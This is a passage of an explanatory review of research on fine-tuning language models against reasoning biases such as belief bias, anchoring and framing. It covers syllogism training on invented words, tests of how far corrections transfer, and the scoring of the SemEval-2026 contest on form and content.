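# Fine-tuning language models against specific reasoning biases: how far the corrections transfer

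## Reasoning biases, corrective training and degrees of transfer

A reasoning bias is an error that runs in a predictable direction, unlike careless guesses of length, which are too long about as often as they are too short. Psychologists have catalogued dozens of these biases in people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text that people wrote, and they make several of the same errors. Researchers have tried to remove individual biases by training a finished model further on examples that target one of them.

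A model may score better after corrective training because it now handles the problem differently, or because it has learned what answers to that kind of problem look like. Telling these apart requires testing the model on new problems, and the choice of problems matters a great deal.

### Three biases

Belief bias, also called a content effect, is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion: "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk." The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were, but people tend to reject it because whales do not walk.

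Anchoring occurs when an estimate shifts towards a number mentioned beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65, although the spin gave no information about the true percentage.

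A framing effect is a change in answer caused by wording the same facts differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, an outbreak threatens 600 lives and the participant picks one of two programmes. In the gain version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under one programme, and the other has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are identical in both versions, but most people take the certain option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version.

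These biases differ in what counts as a right answer, which affects what a model can be trained on. A single syllogism has a correct verdict. In the disease problem, either choice is defensible and the only error is switching between them when the wording changes, so a tester needs both versions to detect it. Anchoring, too, can be detected only by comparing an estimate with one made after seeing a different number or no number.

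### Belief bias in people and in models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same logic problems to people and five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems because the published ones are online and may well be in the models' training data. Each logical form had versions whose content agreed with common belief, contradicted it, or consisted of nonsense words.

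On syllogisms, people and all five models answered more accurately when a conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity. Most of the effect came from their accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". The opposite tendency, to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, was weaker in people and in most of the models.

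The effect of content also depended on the difficulty of the task. Implausible content did not significantly reduce accuracy for people or models on one-step inferences (if puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are...). The effect was large again in the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. Both people and models do better on this task when the rule is realistic than when it is arbitrary.

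Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, the two models with general training to follow instructions, were not consistently less biased than the others. A few solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy a little but did not remove the content effect. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended strongly to call every nonsense argument valid, whatever its logic, so removing the influence of belief is not enough by itself to make models reason logically. Lampinen and colleagues closed by asking whether models might reason more reliably after "targeted formal education", as people with more schooling seem to.

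### How biased recent models are

The best models now show little belief bias on short syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured belief bias as accuracy where belief and logic agree minus accuracy where they conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of all items correctly and had a gap of 0.9 percentage points. Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The mean gap across all 14 was 10.8 points, and the small Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of 46.9 points.

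That last figure may not measure belief bias alone. The dataset counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and by the paper's item counts, a model that always answered "invalid" would get 64 of the 82 agreeing items right but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones. It would show a "belief bias" of 52 points even though belief played no part in its answers. Llama 3.2 3B recognised just 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its gap may come from a general tendency to answer "invalid". The same problem can affect comparisons of bias before and after training, because a change in how often the model gives one answer can be mistaken for a change in reasoning.

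*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of models on anchoring and framing. It tested 45 models on eight biases, which did not include belief bias. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, filled each in 25 ways, and presented every scenario at five levels of detail, which gave more than 2.8 million responses. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models tested.

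The averages hide a large difference between biases. On framing, o4-mini gave biased answers 6% of the time, compared with 87% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On anchoring, the rates ranged only from 19%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 51%. The differences between strong and weak models evidently matter more for framing than for anchoring. Knipper and colleagues also observed that models trained to reason at length resisted framing better than others of similar size, but showed no comparable gain on the other biases. They found that the benefit of size levelled off beyond about 32 billion parameters.

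There are two reasons to treat these percentages with caution. First, the score counts biased choices without subtracting a control condition, so a weak model that picks options almost at random will also give some answers that count as biased. Second, the paper illustrates framing with a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Unlike the disease problem, this question can be answered by subtraction, so a model that is good at arithmetic may pass without being consistent across wordings in general.

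In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen questions from psychology experiments to twelve models, asking each model each question a hundred times. Ten questions concern beliefs, such as probabilities and estimates. The other six concern preferences about risk and delay, where "rational" means consistent with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. The larger and newer models were mostly rational on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally more than half the time, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus eight each, and Llama 3 70B five. The trend reversed on the preference questions, where larger or newer models gave fewer rational answers than smaller or older ones.

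Two of the sixteen questions test relevant biases. One is an anchoring question from the 1974 work. The other describes the same outcomes once as a gain and once as a loss. In both versions, the choice is between ending up $1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $1,000 or $2,000 richer.

| Model | Anchoring question: rational answers | Gain and loss pair: rational answers |
|---|---|---|
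| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 100% |

Llama 3 70B shows the opposite pattern of biases from GPT-4 and Gemini. A model can evidently be free of one bias and still show another, which is some justification for treating biases one at a time. But each cell rests on a single question, and even a hundred runs of that question don't test whether the result holds for others. The questions are also classic test items that have been published and widely copied, like the bat-and-ball puzzle. A model that already knows how many UN members are African doesn't need to estimate the number, so the question can't test it for anchoring. The models tested date from 2022 to 2024.

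Bini and colleagues tried to correct the biases by prompting. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points on questions about preferences and three on questions about beliefs. When they added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and a warning not to make those mistakes, the share of rational answers on three questions about risk was about 29 points lower than with the plain instruction. If describing a bias to a model can make the bias worse, training looks more promising, or is at least untested.

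Newer models still show anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, thirty decision scenarios covering six biases. Only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in every model. Longer deliberation did not reduce it. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to an error count given in the prompt, while two Gemini models largely kept to their own count. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports shifts towards the anchor in all ten models it covers, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

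### Methods of corrective training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a finished model on example answers. The trainers collect problems that provoke the bias, attach an unbiased answer to each, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a higher probability to every word of that answer. They do this by minimising −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the problem and yₜ is the t-th word (strictly, word fragment) of the example answer. This sum doesn't depend on how the model arrives at the answer, so learning a superficial cue that happens to predict the answer can lower it just as well as learning a rule of logic.

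LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A layer that used the weight matrix W now uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, training adjusts 65,536 numbers in that layer instead of 16.8 million. LoRA determines only which numbers training adjusts, so trainers can combine it with SFT or reinforcement learning.

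In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and a program, a person or another model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. For a syllogism, the reward can be 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Unlike SFT, which trains the model to imitate supplied answers and sometimes reasoning, RL reinforces whatever led the model to a right answer, including shortcuts.

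### Degrees of transfer

Both kinds of training can reward a shortcut, so the useful evidence comes from problems that differ from the training set. They can differ slightly or a lot. Suppose the training set contains the syllogism about whales.

| Test | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained item | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. Valid or invalid? | Valid |
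| New item in the same template | All birds fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore penguins fly. Valid or invalid? | Valid |
| Paraphrase | Whales count as mammals, and there is no mammal that does not walk. Whales, then, walk. Valid or invalid? | Valid |
| Isomorphic problem with a new story | Everything in the museum's east wing is glass. The blacksmith's anvils stand in the east wing. So the anvils are glass. Valid or invalid? | Valid |
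| New answer format or longer problem | All mammals walk. Everything that walks has knees. Whales are mammals. What follows about whales? | They walk and have knees |

A model that has memorised its training answers fails the penguin problem, while one that has learned to respond to a sentence pattern solves it but may fail the paraphrase. An isomorphic problem has the same logical structure as the original but a different story, vocabulary or numbers, so success there is much harder to attribute to wording. The last row tests whether the model can use the inference when it isn't given two verdicts to choose from, or when the argument has an extra step. The rows don't form a strict order, though. A model might solve the anvil problem and still fail the open question because its training taught it to reply with a single word.

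A held-out test uses items kept out of training. It can measure any of the degrees of transfer below the first row. If its items come from the same template as the training items, it measures transfer no further than the penguin example, however many items it has.

In all five rows, the right answer is the one that sounds wrong. A model could have learned to call an argument valid whenever its conclusion is absurd, and it would pass every time without checking whether the conclusion follows. Changing one word can reveal this shortcut. "Some mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" has the same absurd conclusion, but the argument is invalid. This is a look-alike problem, worded like a familiar one but altered so that the correct answer differs. A model with ordinary belief bias gets it right by rejecting the absurd conclusion without checking the logic, so look-alikes are informative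 only alongside the other tests.

Anchoring and framing also need look-alikes. For anchoring, the number mentioned beforehand should sometimes be real evidence, such as last year's figure for the quantity in question, since a model trained to disregard every number in the prompt would wrongly ignore it. For framing, the two versions should sometimes describe different outcomes. If the certain option in the loss version is that 300 of the 600 people die, it saves 300 people instead of 200, and a model that has only learned to repeat its earlier choice will miss the improvement.

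These tests can distinguish three outcomes of training. Full correction means that the model answers correctly on isomorphic problems, in unfamiliar formats, and on look-alikes. Suppression removes the biased answer only on items that resemble the training items, and the bias returns when the story or format changes. Over-correction is a new error in the direction opposite to the bias, such as calling the argument with "some mammals" valid. It is arguably worse than suppression, because it spoils answers that the model got right before training, while suppression leaves the model about where it was on other problems.

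Models may over-correct even when nobody has trained them against a specific bias. In Kraishan's experiment, the framing effect ran backwards in all seven models, by an average of about a third of the answer scale. He suggests that general training towards answers people prefer may have pushed the models past neutrality, but he calls this an interpretation, and it rests on only five framing scenarios. The reversal is not universal. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) asked models to find security flaws in program code and varied the wording around it, and every model moved in the direction the wording suggested.

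## Belief bias: fine-tuning on syllogisms made of invented words

Of the three biases, belief bias is the simplest to train against, because every syllogism has a right answer determined by logic and a short program can generate thousands of them. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, fine-tuned two models on syllogisms with made-up nouns. A sentence like "All schluiev are cycleewn" is neither believable nor unbelievable, so judging conclusions by their content doesn't help a model get the training answers right. The researchers then tested whether the models still ignored content when the nouns were real.

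### The 64 premise patterns

Each premise in a syllogism takes one of four forms: "all a are b", "no a are b", "some a are b" or "some a are not b". Two premises therefore give 16 combinations. The premises share one term, and each can mention it first or second, which makes four arrangements and 64 patterns in all. At least one conclusion about the other two terms follows in 27 of these patterns, and none follows in the other 37.

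The figure of 27 depends on two conventions. Conclusions may run in either direction, from a to c or from c to a, and every class has at least one member. Without the assumption about members, "all b are a; all b are c; therefore some a are c" fails, since there might be no b at all. Traditional logic accepts such inferences, but modern logic does not. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026), which counts forms together with their conclusions, lists 24 that are valid in traditional logic, nine of which modern logic rejects. Under the modern convention, five of the 27 patterns would have no valid conclusion. People choose the traditional answer to those five only 1% to 16% of the time. A model trained on this answer key learns the traditional convention along with the logic, so a test that used the modern one would mark its answers to those five patterns wrong.

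In this multiple-choice task, the model reads two premises and nine options listed in random order: the four sentence forms in both directions, plus "Nothing follows". Several options can be correct. If all siameses are cats and all cats are felines, then all siameses are felines, some siameses are felines, and some felines are siameses. The researchers let each model write two or three conclusions and counted the answer as correct if at least one conclusion was.

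### Training and test items

The researchers built the training syllogisms from 4,000 invented words. In each of 100 passes, they trained the model on one new syllogism for each of the 64 patterns, followed by the correct conclusions, for a total of 6,400 syllogisms. They kept the version that did best on 64 extra syllogisms made from another 1,000 invented words. They used LoRA with matrices of rank 32 and applied it only to part of the attention mechanism, which determines how much each word affects the processing of the others.

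The two models, Pythia-1.4B and the larger LLaMA-3 8B, were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no general training to follow instructions.

The researchers built the test syllogisms from ten sets of three real nouns, such as siameses, cats and felines. They made 640 "believable" syllogisms, ten for each of the 64 patterns, in which the premises and any valid conclusions are true. They also made 270 "unbelievable" ones, ten for each of the 27 valid patterns, in which the valid conclusions are false. An example of an unbelievable syllogism is: "No siameses are cats; all felines are cats; therefore no siameses are felines."

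The researchers compared fine-tuning with two methods that need no training. One was to ask the model to think step by step before answering. The other was to put five solved examples in the prompt, all made of invented words. These examples had either the same pattern as the question or different patterns.

### Accuracy before and after training

| Model and method | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Nothing follows |
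|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, step-by-step prompt | 70.74% | 52.59% | 0.83% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, five examples, other patterns | 67.53% | 62.96% | 1.85% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, five examples, same pattern | 77.16% | 73.09% | 1.39% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned | 94.94% | 99.38% | 97.13% |
| Pythia-1.4B, step-by-step prompt | 31.11% | 32.96% | 1.94% |
| Pythia-1.4B, five examples, other patterns | 37.41% | 32.72% | 1.57% |
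| Pythia-1.4B, five examples, same pattern | 43.07% | 36.91% | 7.13% |
| Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned | 91.48% | 90.74% | 93.98% |

For comparison, people get about 45% of the valid patterns right and 41% of the others.

Before training, LLaMA was 18 points less accurate when the correct conclusion was unbelievable than when it was believable. Bertolazzi and colleagues express this content effect as a share of the believable score, which gives (52.59 − 70.74) / 70.74 = −25.66%. (Another table in the paper gives −10.44% for this model, which doesn't match the accuracies beside it.) After training, the effect was +4.68%, so the model did slightly better on unbelievable conclusions. This could be a mild over-correction, but the believable score had a standard deviation of about seven points over three runs, so the difference may well be noise.

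The researchers also counted how often a model gave a believable conclusion when the correct one was unbelievable, and how often it did the reverse. For LLaMA, the first rate fell from 22% to 4% after fine-tuning, and the second from 12% to 1%. They interpret this as a sign that only fine-tuning removes the bias, although the first error remained slightly more common. The measure is too coarse to settle this, because another language model labelled the conclusions as believable or unbelievable, and its labels differed from human ones about 7% of the time.

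Before training, Pythia's accuracy showed no sign of belief bias, at about a third on both believable and unbelievable items. Training raised both scores to about 91%. The bias appeared only in how often Pythia gave each type of conclusion. Before training, it gave a believable conclusion 52% of the time when the correct one was unbelievable, and an unbelievable conclusion 35% of the time when the correct one was believable. Training cut these rates to 21% and 20%. The results for both models therefore suggest that fine-tuning reduces belief bias, but for Pythia the only evidence comes from this coarser measure of which type of conclusion it gave.

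The five examples in the prompt narrowed LLaMA's gap from 18 points to between four and five without fine-tuning. The examples may not account for all of that change, because those prompts also asked for an immediate answer instead of step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning's clearest advantage over the prompt examples was on patterns from which nothing follows. In one case, LLaMA saw examples of the same pattern as the question, all with the answer "Nothing follows", but still concluded from "all siameses are felines" and "all cats are felines" that some cats are siameses.

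The experiment also doesn't show that the invented words caused the improvement. The researchers suggest they did, but they didn't train a comparison model on the same patterns with real nouns, and they list this kind of comparison as future work. A model trained on ordinary syllogisms, with a balanced mix of believable and absurd conclusions, might have done just as well.

### The atmosphere heuristic

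LLaMA improved most at recognising that nothing follows from the premises, from 0.83% to 97.13%. Belief could have contributed to the original failure, since the options for these items included true statements that the premises didn't support. But models also fail this way when their beliefs don't favour any conclusion. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models on all 64 syllogism patterns, using unrelated nouns such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. The models almost never answered "nothing follows", even on the 37 patterns for which it is correct.

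A better explanation is the atmosphere heuristic, which psychologists proposed in 1935 to account for human errors. It chooses the form of the conclusion using only the premises' quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some". If both premises are universal ("all" or "no"), the conclusion is too; otherwise it begins with "some". The conclusion is affirmative if both premises are affirmative, and otherwise negative. For example, two premises with "all" give a conclusion with "all", and a "no" and a "some... are not" give "some... are not". Someone who followed these rules would find 62.5% of the correct conclusions on valid patterns and would never answer that nothing follows.

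Before fine-tuning, LLaMA's answers closely fit the heuristic, which predicted 92% of the model's correct conclusions on valid patterns and 83% of its mistakes where no conclusion follows. For example, when told that all chickadees are winged animals and all birds are winged animals, LLaMA concluded both that all chickadees are birds and that all birds are chickadees. The heuristic predicts both conclusions, while a preference for believable statements would explain only the first.

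*Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023) had already tested GPT-3.5 for atmosphere effects when Bertolazzi and colleagues applied such theories to language models, though they thought they were the first. They added a comparison with a fine-tuned model. After fine-tuning, the heuristic predicted none of LLaMA's few remaining mistakes on patterns with no valid conclusion. On valid patterns, 48 of the 329 conclusions LLaMA wrote were wrong, and 58% of those fit a different error that people also make, illicit conversion, which is reading "all X are Y" as if it also said "all Y are X".

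The training therefore corrected at least two errors, and the larger gain had little to do with belief. More ordinary training can also produce some of that gain. The instruction-trained version of LLaMA-3 8B, which had no special practice with syllogisms, recognised 30% of the cases where no conclusion follows, but it still had a belief gap of 13 points.

### Pythia's contradictory answers

Fine-tuned Pythia scored 93.98% on syllogisms with no valid conclusion, but 73.91% of its answers to the believable syllogisms contradicted themselves, up from 18.91% before training. Nearly all of these answers gave both "Nothing follows" and a conclusion. The scoring rule always counts such an answer as correct for the 37 patterns without a valid conclusion, and counts it as correct for the other 27 if the conclusion given is right. Pythia could therefore get a perfect score without deciding whether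 anything followed. LLaMA contradicted itself in only 0.31% of its answers after training.

An appendix to the paper gives stricter scores, which count only the first conclusion each model wrote and come from the best of the three runs.

| Model | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, before | 63.70% | 57.04% | 0.81% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned | 81.11% | 90.00% | 99.73% |
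| Pythia-1.4B, before | 16.30% | 18.89% | 0.27% |
| Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned | 62.59% | 63.33% | 90.27% |

Pythia did learn something. Its first conclusion was "Nothing follows" for 90% of the syllogisms where that was correct, and it still gave a correct conclusion first for 63% of the valid ones, though this was far below 91%.

LLaMA's first answers were nine points more accurate on unbelievable items than on believable ones. The unbelievable items may have been easier, because the two kinds of item combine the nouns differently and there were only ten sets of nouns. Training on invented words seems unlikely to have taught the model to prefer absurd conclusions.

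### Longer arguments

The researchers also tested arguments with more premises than the models had seen in training. In the 28 patterns that contain a premise with "all", they split that premise into a chain. "All schluiev are cycleewn", for example, became "All schluiev are gleows; all gleows are cycleewn". The conclusion stays the same, but reaching it takes an extra step.

| Model | 2 premises | 3 premises | 4 premises |
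|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, before | 44.64% | 39.64% | 31.79% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned | 99.05% | 94.17% | 85.36% |
| Pythia-1.4B, before | 18.21% | 11.07% | 7.86% |
| Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned | 83.33% | 67.14% | 53.57% |

Both fine-tuned models remained far more accurate than the originals at every length, so some of the training carried over. Bertolazzi and colleagues still treat the decline on longer arguments as support for the idea that the models had learned a sophisticated kind of pattern matching. The evidence for this is weaker for LLaMA than for Pythia. The fine-tuned LLaMA was 14 points less accurate with four premises than with two, but the original LLaMA's accuracy fell by 13 points, so the longer arguments may just be harder. The fine-tuned Pythia's accuracy fell by 30 points and the original's by 10, though the original was only 18% accurate with two premises and couldn't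 have fallen much further.

This test measures whether the logic extends to longer arguments. Because all its nouns were invented, it can't show whether belief bias returns when an argument is long and its conclusion is absurd.

### What the tests left unvaried

Because the training data covered all 64 patterns, a model could have memorized the answer for each combination of two quantifiers and a word order. This would remove belief bias from the test, since the memorized answers don't depend on content, but it wouldn't help with arguments that don't fit these patterns. To tell whether the model had memorized answers or learned a general rule, the researchers would have had to leave some patterns out of the training data and test the model on them.

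The real nouns in the test did not appear in training, so the test was a stronger check of transfer than new syllogisms made from the training words. But the test items kept the same sentence frames ("All X are Y"), without paraphrases, and the same nine answer options. None asked the model to judge whether a complete argument was valid, which is how most studies measure belief bias.

The test included unbelievable conclusions only for valid arguments, so it could not compare invalid arguments that have believable conclusions with invalid arguments that have unbelievable ones. That comparison matters most because people and models show belief bias mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Fine-tuned LLaMA rejected 97% of those arguments, so little ordinary belief bias can remain on invalid arguments. But the test could not show whether the model had over-corrected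 and come to accept unbelievable conclusions too readily, because that would appear on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues say themselves that they don't know whether the ability carries over to "real-life scenarios with linguistically richer expressions".

### Later tests: leaving out lengths

Two follow-up studies from 2025 left syllogistic arguments of certain lengths out of training, but neither left out whole patterns.

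Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, gave models a list of about 40 statements in invented words and a conclusion that follows from them. The models had to pick out the smallest set of statements that proves the conclusion. The problems cover seven types of inference, each of which can include chains of "all" statements of various lengths. The researchers fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on all lengths, then on all but the five shortest for each type, and then on all but the five longest.

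Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025) set the same task for three Qwen2.5 models in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*. The table gives their accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Short, in training | Short, left out | Long, in training | Long, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-base | 99% | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 76% | 83% | 82% |
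| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91% | 57% | 81% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 71% | 94% | 81% |

All four models did much worse on short arguments when they had trained only on longer ones. This is odd if they have learned a rule, because anyone who can work out that all a are d from "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d" should also be able to work out that all a are c from the first two premises.

Part of the problem is that the models tend to give long answers. When Vargas Guzmán and colleagues also accepted valid proofs with unnecessary statements added, GPT-4o-mini gained nine points on the left-out short arguments and 26 points on the shortest. The models also sometimes confused one type of inference with another that ends in the same kind of conclusion, then made up a premise to complete the wrong proof.

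The loss also varied a great deal by type. In one type, all a are b, all c are d, and some a are not d, so some b are not c. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on short versions of this type fell from 91% to 20% when training left them out. When the model was instead trained to find the statement that a proof by contradiction would depend on, leaving out the same lengths of the same type lowered accuracy only from 96% to 90%. Generalization therefore depended on the task as well as on the argument's logical form.

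LLaMA's fall from 99% to 85% could be because longer arguments are harder or because its training didn't include them. FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini did about as badly on long arguments whether or not they had trained on arguments of that length, which suggests that length itself is the difficulty. But the Qwen models lost 13 to 17 points when training left the long arguments out. The amount of training may explain the difference, since GPT-4o-mini trained on about 100 million tokens, while the Qwen models had 1,000 examples for each type and length. The models differ too, so this is only a guess. Nobody trained a version of LLaMA on four premises for comparison, so it isn't clear which explanation applies to it.

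As a remedy, Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried meta-learning, by which they mean giving the model three solved examples of the same inference type with each training problem, so that it practises finding a pattern in examples and applying it. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 81% to 90% on arguments longer than those in training and from 71% to 76% on shorter ones. The scores were 97% and 83% when the solved examples had the left-out lengths, but those lengths were then no longer new to the model. All seven inference types appeared in training, so they leave the question of whether examples of one type help with another to later work.

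These studies both trained and tested models on invented words, so the models had no beliefs about the content to set aside. They show that training on syllogisms can fail to transfer even to simpler versions of the same arguments. Whether belief bias comes back on an unfamiliar pattern remains untested.

### From invented facts to natural text

Training on invented material can improve performance on ordinary text. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on generated problems raised a small model's score by about ten points on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in natural language. The model was Qwen 3-1.7B. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on fictional facts set in templates, and the models improved on real questions that require combining several facts. The fictional facts had nothing in common with the real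 ones, so the models can't have improved by memorising answers.

This makes it more plausible that LLaMA's training would help with richer language, but neither result is about belief bias. A model can become more accurate overall and still do better when the conclusion is believable than when it isn't. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) is an entry in a contest whose stated aim is to separate form from content.

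The transfer is weaker when the premises aren't in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 69 pairs of premises in nonsense words, without their conclusions, and then asked what followed without repeating the premises. The model did better than chance, but much worse than when it had the same training sentences in its prompt. The researchers suggest that it may have succeeded mostly where a valid conclusion was also the most likely continuation of the wording. This task differs from LLaMA's, which always supplied the premises, but people often leave premises unstated in everyday reasoning.

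Training on invented facts may also damage a model's factual knowledge. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024) describes training LLaMA-3.1-70B on deductions from unknown facts, with gains on logic and mathematics benchmarks. The researchers found that a method to prevent forgetting was critical, probably because the invented facts would otherwise displace real ones. The fine-tuned LLaMA in the 2024 syllogism study could reason correctly from the false premise that no siameses are cats, but the study reports no test of whether the model had lost real facts.

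## Belief bias: the SemEval-2026 contest on form and content

A contest in early 2026 filled three gaps in the invented-word study by varying the wording, testing whether systems could judge the validity of complete arguments, and including invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. It was Task 11 of SemEval-2026, part of a yearly series in which research teams build systems for the same language task and run them on the same test. The teams built systems to judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of whether its content is believable. They could use any method, so the results allow some comparison between fine-tuning and methods that leave a model's weights unchanged.

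### Four groups and four subtasks

The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, in four groups of nearly equal size.

| Group | Example | Training items |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All cats are animals; Luna is a cat; therefore Luna is an animal. | 240 |
| Valid, unbelievable | All birds can swim; eagles are birds; therefore eagles can swim. | 240 |
| Invalid, believable | All dogs have fur; some pets have fur; therefore some pets are dogs. | 234 |
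| Invalid, unbelievable | All rocks are soft; all clouds are soft; therefore rocks are clouds. | 246 |

The actual items have more varied wording than these. One has the premise "It is certain that no fish belong to the class of mammals". In the 2024 study, this would have been "No fish are mammals".

| Subtask | Languages | Irrelevant premises | Test items | Ranked entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
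| 1 | English | No | 191 | 35 |
| 2 | English | Yes | 190 | 14 |
| 3 | Twelve | No | 192 | 13 |
| 4 | Twelve | Yes | 192 | 15 |

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* gives the size of the first test set. The other three sizes are inferred from published accuracies, which rise in steps of about half a percentage point. The twelve languages include Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. If the organisers spread the items evenly, each language has only 16 items, or four per group, which is too few to compare languages.

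In Subtasks 2 and 4, a system must also pick out the premises that the conclusion depends on. The organisers grade this with an F1 score, which combines the share of chosen premises that are relevant with the share of relevant premises that the system chose.

### Measuring the content effect

The contest measures bias by comparing a system's accuracy across the four groups. With V and I for valid and invalid, and B and U for believable and unbelievable, the formula is:

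content effect = ¼ × (|VB − IB| + |VU − IU| + |VB − VU| + |IB − IU|)

The first two differences compare valid with invalid arguments, and the last two compare believable with unbelievable ones. Some made-up models show how the measure behaves.

| Model | VB | VU | IB | IU | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only by belief | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Always answers "valid" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 |
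| Mild belief bias | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| Mild over-correction | 70% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 20 |

As in the comparison of 14 models, a general preference for one verdict can look like belief bias. The measure also drops the sign of each difference, so belief bias and an over-correction of the same size get the same score. A reader needs the four separate accuracies to know which one a system has.

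The contest ranks entries by a score that combines accuracy with the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

In Subtasks 2 and 4, the score uses the average of accuracy and F1 instead of accuracy alone. When the score uses accuracy alone and a test has 48 items per group, a single wrong answer lowers one group's accuracy by 2.08 points. That group appears in two of the four differences, so the content effect is 1.04 points and the score falls from 100 to 58.05.

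The distribution of mistakes can affect the score more than their number. A system with four wrong answers, one in each group, would be equally accurate in all four groups and score 97.9, 40 points more than the system with one wrong answer.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, by a team at Charles University in Prague, includes an analysis of how large a content effect an unbiased system should expect by chance. Suppose a system has the same probability a of answering correctly in every group, and each group has N items. The accuracy of one group, in percentage points, then has a standard deviation of 100√(a(1 − a)/N). The difference between two groups has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and the average absolute size of such a difference is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiplying these gives:

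expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a)/(πN))

With 48 items per group, an unbiased system with 98% accuracy has an expected content effect of about 2.3, which would more than halve its score. At 89% accuracy, the expected effect is about 5.1. The team compared the Subtask 1 entries with simulated unbiased systems and found that only four entries had a significantly different content effect. Most differences in rank are therefore weak evidence about belief bias. A bigger test would help less than one might expect, because even with 1,000 items, one wrong answer would lower an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points.

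### The Habib University system

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report perfect scores on the first three subtasks. The team, from Habib University in Karachi, fine-tuned DeBERTa models, which read a text and return a label, here "valid" or "invalid". They are much smaller than the models behind chatbots. For these subtasks, the team started from versions that other researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

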